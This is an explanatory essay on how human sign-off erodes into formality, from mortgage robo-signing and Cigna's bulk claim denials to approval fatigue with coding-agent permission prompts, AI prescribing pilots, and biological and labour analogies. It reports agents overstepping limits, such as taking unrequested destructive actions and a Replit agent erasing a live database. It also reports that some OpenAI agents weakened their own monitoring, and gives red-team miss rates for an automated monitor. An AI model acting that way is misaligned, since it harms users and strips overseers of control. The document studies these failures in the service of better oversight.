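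Jeffrey Stephan, who led one such team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Even if he did nothing else in a 40-hour week, he had about a minute for each. In 2010 Thomas Cox, a lawyer volunteering for a borrower in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath. Stephan said that he did not read every paragraph or check that the supporting papers were attached. He also did not sign in front of a notary, although the affidavits stated that he had.

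GMAC and several large banks suspended foreclosures while they checked their paperwork. The banks argued that the faults were mostly technical, since most of the borrowers really had fallen behind. That may well be true, but the affidavits were meant to identify borrowers who had not fallen behind, or who owed less than the bank's computer showed. In 2012 five mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It required anyone who signed an affidavit to have reviewed the records personally.

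Courts had accepted such papers for years. Most borrowers never contested their foreclosure, so nobody asked the signers what they had done.

### What Cigna's doctors signed

Cigna began denying claims in batches to avoid the cost of human judgement. Before the PXDX system, a nurse screened each claim and a doctor reviewed it, and former executives told ProPublica that refusing a single claim could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a low-cost test was often cheaper than questioning it. If a review costs 300 dollars, refusing to pay for a 350-dollar test saves the insurer only 50. The expense of review therefore protected patients even when no doctor looked at their claims. Once software could find the mismatches and a doctor could sign the denials in bulk, refusing a claim cost almost nothing.

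One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 denials, or 0.2 seconds each, compared with an average of 1.2 seconds per case in the company's documents. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Cigna also gave each type of task a "handle time". The company told ProPublica that this was the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, and others understood it as the most time they should spend.

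Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a patients' lawsuit, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It also says they will reverse a denial on appeal if the patient shows that the treatment was necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

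Even by Cigna's account, the doctors worked mainly from the claim's codes and the company's policy, which the software had already compared. More time would have helped them little without the patient's medical record. For instance, they could not have learned from a billing code that Nick van Terheyden's blood test had confirmed a deficiency.

Appeals catch only some of the errors. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that, according to the patients' lawsuit, about 80 per cent of appeals against Cigna's denials succeeded. If 5 per cent of patients appealed, as Cigna expected, and 80 per cent of them won, then patients would have appealed 15,000 of the 300,000 denials in early 2022 and won 12,000. Nobody would have looked again at the other 285,000. The 80 and 5 per cent figures may not describe the same claims, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so one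 can't assume that 80 per cent of the unappealed denials were wrong too.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's evidence that PXDX had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed other patients to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans and violated a California law that lets only a qualified clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary. The court had to take the allegations as true at that stage, and it reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the software. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes the judge's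 view that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" has not made the decision the plan requires.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dropped another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, both sides asked for slightly more time to question one last company witness. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a similar lawsuit in Connecticut and gives the trial date as 30 November 2027, more than four years after patients first sued.

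### Why the signature outlasts the judgement

The Dutch grants office removed the officials who pressed the button once a new law made them unnecessary. GMAC and Cigna could not do the same, because courts required affidavits and many states required a doctor to review denials. Both companies kept the signatures but saved money by having the signers give cases little or no thought. A judge could easily see whether a form was signed, but somebody had to question Stephan under oath or obtain Cigna's internal spreadsheets to find out whether the signer had considered the case.

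Workload is the most obvious reason judgement disappears, but the way managers measure work also matters. A scorecard that counts finished cases immediately shows when a doctor slows down to read, but it doesn't record wrongly refused claims, and the patients who pay the bills may never complain. Even a conscientious reviewer therefore has a reason to hurry.

Reviewers need access to the facts, and extra time or better incentives can't replace it. The Dutch officials could open a family's file but couldn't see why the model had selected it. By Cigna's own description, its doctors relied on codes and policies. Reviewers also need the power to act on their doubts, which the officials facing the all-or-nothing rule mostly lacked. Laws that have since tried to define real review, in response to automated denials, have to address all these conditions as well as who signs.

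### When the person can see that the machine is wrong

A child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows that people can keep real discretion while working with an algorithm. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a computer model has given the worker a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

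For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of these scores, and the workers didn't know. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that the workers had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

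These workers knew more about each case than Cigna's doctors did. They had heard or read the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves, so they could check the score against what they knew. Deciding about one child was also a normal piece of work for them, rather than one click among 50.

Discretion can also let prejudice in, as it did when Dutch officials gave girls smaller grants, but in Allegheny County it seems to have reduced a racial disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for those about white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The 20-point figure comes from a simulation, because the county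 never let the algorithm decide alone. The smaller gap also doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better.

Both studies come from one county soon after it began using the tool, when many of the workers had probably learned to judge calls without a score. Workers who have seen a score beside every call since their first day might find it harder to tell when the score is wrong.

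## Are AI agents already moving people out of approval steps?

Programmers who work with AI agents face a decision much like that of the call workers in Allegheny County, but they may face it hundreds of times a day. A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Some commands only list the contents of a folder, while others can delete a database or publish private files, so many agents ask for permission before they run a command. The agent's maker can record the programmers' answers, so we have unusually detailed figures on how people respond to repeated requests for approval.

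### Do people read permission prompts?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of its permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of its plans for the work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate is ambiguous, just as a low override rate is in other settings. When an action would take OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, outside its restricted workspace, a second AI system reviews it. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use, this reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of such actions, a higher rate than among Anthropic's users. The two companies' figures cover different mixes of actions, so they are only roughly comparable.

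Anthropic therefore planted faults in a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

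Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model decides whether the agent may act. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of them and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts can be used to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

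The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers had caught auto mode's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16.

The testers' attention also declined with repetition, which researchers call approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

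The experiment's findings probably apply more to tired people with little at stake than to programmers guarding their own work, who might read more carefully if they would have to explain a lost database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

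Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Serious harm here means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

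### How the prompt stopped being the default

Many users had found ways around the prompts before Anthropic replaced them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired user who clicks "don't ask again" can permanently remove the check for that kind of command.

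*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files. (In "YOLO mode", an agent can do anything without asking for approval.) Weak user review contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 cases, users had set actions to be approved automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

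On 14 August 2026, a week after announcing the change, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large business customers initially had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back to manual approval, and the agent goes back to asking for approval after auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

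Other companies have made similar changes. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding company Cursor made automated review the default for new users, and that only about 7 per cent of chats now involve an interruption. OpenAI says Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than in manual mode.

The permission prompt became a formality for many users, who then bypassed it, and its makers later removed it from the normal workflow. This took about 18 months from Claude Code's launch, whereas AT&T took 59 years to finish replacing its local operators. Very little depended on the prompts, since no law required them and no later step used the reasons for a user's answer. The supplier could also change the default for many customers at once, so individual firms didn't have to decide that human approval was too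 slow.

### Prompts that people do read

People supervise AI agents better with fewer prompts and plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant's job required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, went beyond the job. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unnecessary ones.

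This is consistent with Anthropic's 13.6 per cent, because the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which needed closer scrutiny, and each prompt described the action in ordinary words. The unrequested actions were also milder, and participants may have welcomed some of them. Nearly nine in ten allowed the assistant to phone the airport, but only one in five let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

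In another group, an AI reviewer handled the safe actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46 per cent of them. So an automated check that finds every problem can still fail if the person it refers them to approves them.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they said yes two-thirds of the time.

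Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem much more likely to closely review the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't, even after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they suggest that warning people won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

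Developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive types of action without looking. Diffs and plans both give a reviewer something concrete to check, which may partly explain why users reject so many plans.

### The queue moves to code review

When people no longer approve each command an agent runs, they have more finished work to review. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes in the morning. Somebody has to read those changes before they go into the product.

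In the earlier queue model, the 25 per cent increase that Anthropic reports would overwhelm a reviewer who can handle ten changes an hour and used to receive eight. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review of agents' code could not keep up.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more code changes but had 91 per cent longer review times. These figures predate the newest agents and don't establish that AI caused the whole difference.

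Developers have responded with shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test can only catch the kinds of mistake its writer thought of. OpenAI responded by training an AI code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built it, wrote that autonomous systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

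### Loss of oversight or a change of kind?

Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. If people shift their effort from approvals to these other methods, oversight could fall less than approvals do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found signs that people are moving out of approval steps. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. If interruptions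 are independent, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session is 31 per cent for experienced users and 19 per cent for the newer ones.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to active monitoring. It cautions that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and that the product's settings at the time pushed newcomers towards manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it.

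The reasons users interrupt agents matter more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These interruptions keep the work on course, but users can't rely on them to prevent an irreversible mistake, because a deletion may take less than a second and a user running three or four agents can't watch them all.

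*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides further evidence for a change of kind. A model sorted the decisions in each session into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. People who knew their subject well also got more out of the agent, as one instruction from them set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

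Both descriptions are therefore right, but for different decisions. People still have a lot of influence over what coding agents build, but much less over the steps in between, where an agent might delete the wrong files or use a password it happened to find. People also seem to be less involved as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

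### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people won't stay good at the oversight they keep. They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a change in the kind of oversight people do is not reassuring.

They support this with studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Other studies found that people treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. For coding agents, the evidence is mostly interviews and developers' own accounts of losing touch with the code they must review. One much-discussed finding is reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe as initial evidence. Much of the research concerns chatbots or older kinds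 of automation. A direct test would measure how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after a year of supervising them.

The decline among Anthropic's testers is evidence of fatigue within a session, which a break might cure. Rest wouldn't help with a loss of skill over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore recommend breaks and rotation for fatigue, and regular work without AI for skill loss.

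The paper's most worrying claim is a conjecture, described as a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signals of user satisfaction. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, and those plans would get even less scrutiny. Each step is plausible, since people tend to prefer models that agree with them. But the paper reports no measurements of the loop in any working agent, and a developer could weaken it by checking approvals against later results before using them for training.

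Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The February figures give some support to the view that users will adapt, because experienced users did change how they supervise. It is unknown whether they also became better at catching serious errors.

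### Prescriptions and product launches

Software may be a poor guide to other work. Reid and colleagues call it the exception rather than the rule, because a computer can test code and errors surface quickly. In law or medicine, finding out whether a decision was right may require a qualified person or take several months.

Utah is reducing human review of some prescriptions. In 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents this as a way to relieve clinics of routine work. Published accounts of the review differ. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' cases in real time and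 the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10 per cent.

A second Utah pilot, which began in October, goes further by letting AI issue new prescriptions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a system from Nolla Health may prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

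These stages are a planned version of what happened informally with coding agents, where people first approve, then monitor, then sample. An advantage of the plan is that physicians give their full attention to a limited number of cases instead of gradually losing interest in an endless series. But small numbers can't rule out rare errors. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 cases without a mistake, the upper limit is 0.6 per cent, which may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

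Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's May 2025 report, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*. Until then, human reviewers had largely decided whether a new feature might violate privacy or spread harmful content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new or complicated issues. Protecting the public therefore depends on how well the questionnaire identifies risk, since nobody will look closely at a dangerous feature classified as routine.

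### Where firms keep or restore a person

Confirmed cases of firms adding human approval after an AI failure are harder to find. Amazon is the best-known example, but the company disputes it. In March 2026 its shopping site had several serious outages. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one of them blocked checkout and account access for six hours. The Pragmatic Engineer and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* both reported that Amazon required senior engineers to sign off. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

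Firms can also respond to a failure with technical limits. After a coding agent from Replit erased a customer's live database in July 2025, the company's chief executive announced a separation between test and live databases and an easier way to restore backups. Such limits appeal to a firm in a hurry because they don't slow the rest of the agent's work.

Some users have kept manual approval for particular tasks without waiting for an accident. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code himself before they go out. An engineer at the business software company Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they aren't a fair sample of customers. Still, they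 suggest that people keep approving actions themselves when a mistake would be hard to undo or would embarrass them in front of others.

### How well do the automated judges judge?

The case for replacing human approval depends on how well the replacement works. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

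Models are much less reliable when they have to judge whether work is good. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). The models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A firm that let a model choose between its own plan and an employee's might therefore end up with the worse one. Firms also can't assume that agents will leave the checks alone, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

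Recognising a destructive command is an easier task, and the automated check is clearly better at it than a tired person. In most of the mistakes on real cases that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The check had to guess what the user meant by a request, which the user already knew. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the record of earlier versions.

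## What lets lower-level parts keep their influence inside a larger whole?

Local knowledge, such as a programmer's knowledge of what a request meant, can keep a part useful inside a much more powerful system. It may be one reason mitochondria still have their own genes.

The free-living bacteria that became mitochondria had thousands of genes. According to Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, today's mitochondria have between one and about 70 genes for proteins. The host cell already had equivalents of many of the lost genes. Others moved to the nucleus, where the cell keeps most of its DNA. The cell now makes the proteins for these genes outside the mitochondria and imports them. Genes are usually safer in the nucleus because cells copy mitochondrial DNA often and protect it less. Most animals also can't easily clear mitochondrial DNA of harmful mutations by recombining different copies.

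It is therefore puzzling that any genes stayed outside the nucleus. Crick's frozen accident doesn't explain this, because genes still move to the nucleus in some species. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells, descend from different bacteria than mitochondria do. Yet *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* adds that both kept many of the same kinds of genes, so something must be preventing those genes from moving.

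### Local control or difficult deliveries

The biologist John Allen proposes that each mitochondrion or chloroplast has to regulate its own energy reactions. In a chloroplast, electrons flow through two large protein complexes, photosystem II and then photosystem I. If one works faster than the other, the imbalance produces molecules that can damage or kill the cell.

Allen (2026), in *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*, imagines a cell with 100 chloroplasts that have no genes. One runs short of photosystem I and signals to the nucleus, which makes more of the proteins but cannot send them to that chloroplast alone. The other 99 now have too much photosystem I, so they signal for more of the other components, and regulation breaks down. A chloroplast with its own copies of the key genes can correct a shortage without disturbing the rest.

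Pea chloroplasts removed from their cells still changed which proteins they made when the flow of electrons changed. This shows that local control exists, but not that it is why the genes stayed in the chloroplast. Allen notes that algae with a single chloroplast per cell keep chloroplast genes. He counts this in favour of local control, but it suggests that misdirected deliveries can't be the whole explanation, because these cells have no other chloroplast to send the proteins to.

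The main rival explanation is that some proteins are hard to import. Many of the remaining genes code for hydrophobic proteins, which repel water and sit inside membranes. These proteins may get stuck on the way in, or the cell may send them to the wrong membrane. But they can sometimes be imported. Researchers have engineered a working nuclear version of the gene for D1, a hydrophobic protein in photosystem II, although in nature that gene is always in the chloroplast.

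Giannakis, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies universal features shaping organelle gene retention*, tested such explanations on over 15,000 genomes from mitochondria and chloroplasts and over 300 whole genomes. Genes were more likely to stay if their proteins were hydrophobic, as the import explanation predicts, or if their proteins sat at the centre of a larger complex. Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston (2024), in *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, connect the second finding to local control, because making the central proteins allows control over when the complex gets built. A model fitted to mitochondria also predicted which genes chloroplasts had kept, and vice versa. The evidence is statistical, but it supports both explanations, and both may well be right.

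Species also differ in how many genes their mitochondria keep. In a model that Veeraragavan and colleagues describe, keeping genes in the mitochondria is worth the extra mutations when an organism's energy demand is high and variable. When demand is low and steady, keeping them in the nucleus works better. Consistent with this, parasites that live inside a host have kept fewer mitochondrial genes, and organisms that can't move away from changing conditions have kept more. Some single-celled parasites that live without oxygen have lost all their mitochondrial DNA, and one known species has no trace of mitochondria.

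### Indispensable but not in control

Mitochondria don't control an animal, even though it would die within minutes if they stopped working. Genes in the nucleus supply most of the proteins that mitochondria need, and cells break down mitochondria that work badly. Mitochondria also wouldn't gain anything by cutting off the energy supply, because they would die with the cell.

In most species, offspring also inherit mitochondria from only one parent. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, interpret this as a form of enforcement. If mitochondria from two parents mixed in one cell, a variant that multiplied faster could displace the others even if it produced less energy. Mitochondria from one parent are nearly identical, which leaves little room for such competition. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, point out that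 this interpretation is popular but disputed.

Plant mitochondria have more influence, sometimes in ways that harm the plant. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production can spread if the plant puts the saved resources into seeds. Nuclear genes are passed on through pollen too, so selection favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production. *Chicken or egg?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several mitochondrial genes that cause male sterility in rice, along with the nuclear genes that suppress each one. Some of the suppressors seem to be older than the sterility genes and probably had a different function first.

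### The parliament of genes

Biologists call a stretch of DNA a selfish genetic element if it increases its own transmission at the expense of the organism's other genes. (The word "selfish" describes the effect and doesn't imply a motive.) A normal gene that an animal inherited from one parent has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of its offspring. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, model an element that reaches a larger share, (1 + t)/2, but reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c. It spreads if

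c < t(1 − c)

If t is 0.5, three-quarters of the offspring inherit the element, and it can spread even if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by almost a third.

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why such elements don't ruin most organisms. When an element reduces the number of offspring an organism has, nearly all the other genes leave fewer copies, so selection favours any of them that suppresses the element. Leigh compared the genes to a parliament in which the majority overrules a small group.

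In the model, a suppressor spreads when suppression costs the organism less than the element does. Weak elements can therefore persist, while strong ones provoke suppression. Selection also tends to make weak elements stronger, until suppressing them becomes worthwhile. If new selfish elements and new suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion of a trait over time is roughly

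kθ/(1 − θ)

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed element causes and θ is the share of genes that would benefit from it. About 4 per cent of the genes in a human female would gain if she had more daughters than sons, so the average distortion would be only about 4 per cent of k.

Suppression in nature can be fast. American fruit flies evolved a way to silence one selfish element, the P element, in less than 40 years. But suppression doesn't always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* discusses elements that may have survived at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

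### Workers that police each other

Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers in a large colony should lay eggs if nothing stopped them:

share that lays = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the relatedness between workers. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so r is only about 0.3, and the formula gives 54 per cent. In a colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 tries, because other workers find and eat the eggs.

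Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared this "policing" in honeybees and nine species of wasp. They measured its effectiveness by how much less often workers' eggs survived than the queen's.

| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 32% | 26% |
| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
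| European hornet | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |

Across all ten species, workers reproduced less where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. Closer kinship didn't explain the restraint, since workers in colonies with a queen reproduced more in the species where they were more closely related. Ten species are a small sample, but colonies without a queen also support the conclusion that policing restrains workers. Policing stops in those colonies, and more than a third of honeybee workers become ready to lay eggs.

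Individual honeybee workers have almost no chance to reproduce, but together they control the colony's reproduction. They decide which larvae become queens by giving a few of them more and richer food. About one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen, whereas roughly half would if larvae could determine their own development. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, larvae grow in sealed cells with enough food to become either a queen or a worker. Up to 20 per cent become queens, and the workers kill the surplus.

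### Which kinds of influence last?

A part is hard to remove if it does something nothing else can do, but only while the whole still needs that function and has no alternative. Parasites living without oxygen stopped needing mitochondrial energy reactions and lost the genes for them. In an institution, managers also have a reason to look for a substitute when depending on a part is expensive.

Local information keeps its value longer when conditions change faster than the part can report them. It loses value when conditions settle or when the centre can observe them directly.

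The side that can manage longer without the other has the power to withhold cooperation. Soybean plants can penalise root bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen because they have many other nodules of bacteria. A mitochondrion has no other cell to go to, so it lacks this power. Withholding cooperation also provokes countermeasures, as selfish genetic elements do when they become too harmful.

Control over how the whole reproduces is probably the most stable source of influence, because the whole can't produce future versions of itself without the part that holds this control. Other parts may still evade it. In one species of stingless bee, for example, some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but lead only 22 per cent of colonies.

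A stable arrangement is not necessarily good for its members. Wilson (2024) observes in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* that a human regime can last whether it serves everyone or only its most powerful members. But people, unlike genes and bees, can organise in advance and bargain for rights they will keep even when they are no longer useful to the whole.

### Strikes at chokepoints

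British coal miners had great power in the early 1970s because most of the country's electricity came from coal. Their strike in 1972 caused power cuts within weeks and won them a large pay rise. During another dispute two years later, the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week, called an election over who governed the country, and lost office.

By the time the miners struck again in 1984, the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations. The stations also burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted a year without causing power cuts, and the miners lost. Coal was still essential, but the government could now last longer without new supplies than the miners could without pay.

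A rare skill may not be enough to keep influence either. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers kept a reduced service going while the government trained replacements.

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped workers win democratic rights because so much of it passed through a few mines, railways and docks that they could shut down. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could reroute tankers around a strike. Mitchell thinks this was one reason governments promoted oil, although oil had many other advantages.

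Workers can use their leverage to slow their replacement. In October 2024 US dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. The contract that followed bars fully automated equipment, but it expires in 2030. By then shippers may have found other routes, or the dockworkers may still be strong enough to renew it.

### Armies, taxes and the vote

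In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that privileges become more equal when a state needs a larger share of its population to fight. Supporters of the idea point to Swedish campaigners' slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and to Britain, which gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918.

Being needed for war has not always won people political power. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814 but kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a mass war. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites shared the vote to prevent revolution. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski found that unrest helped explain why poorer men got the vote, whereas women mostly got it because parties expected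 to gain from their support. If these accounts are right, people's ability to cause unrest mattered at least as much as their usefulness.

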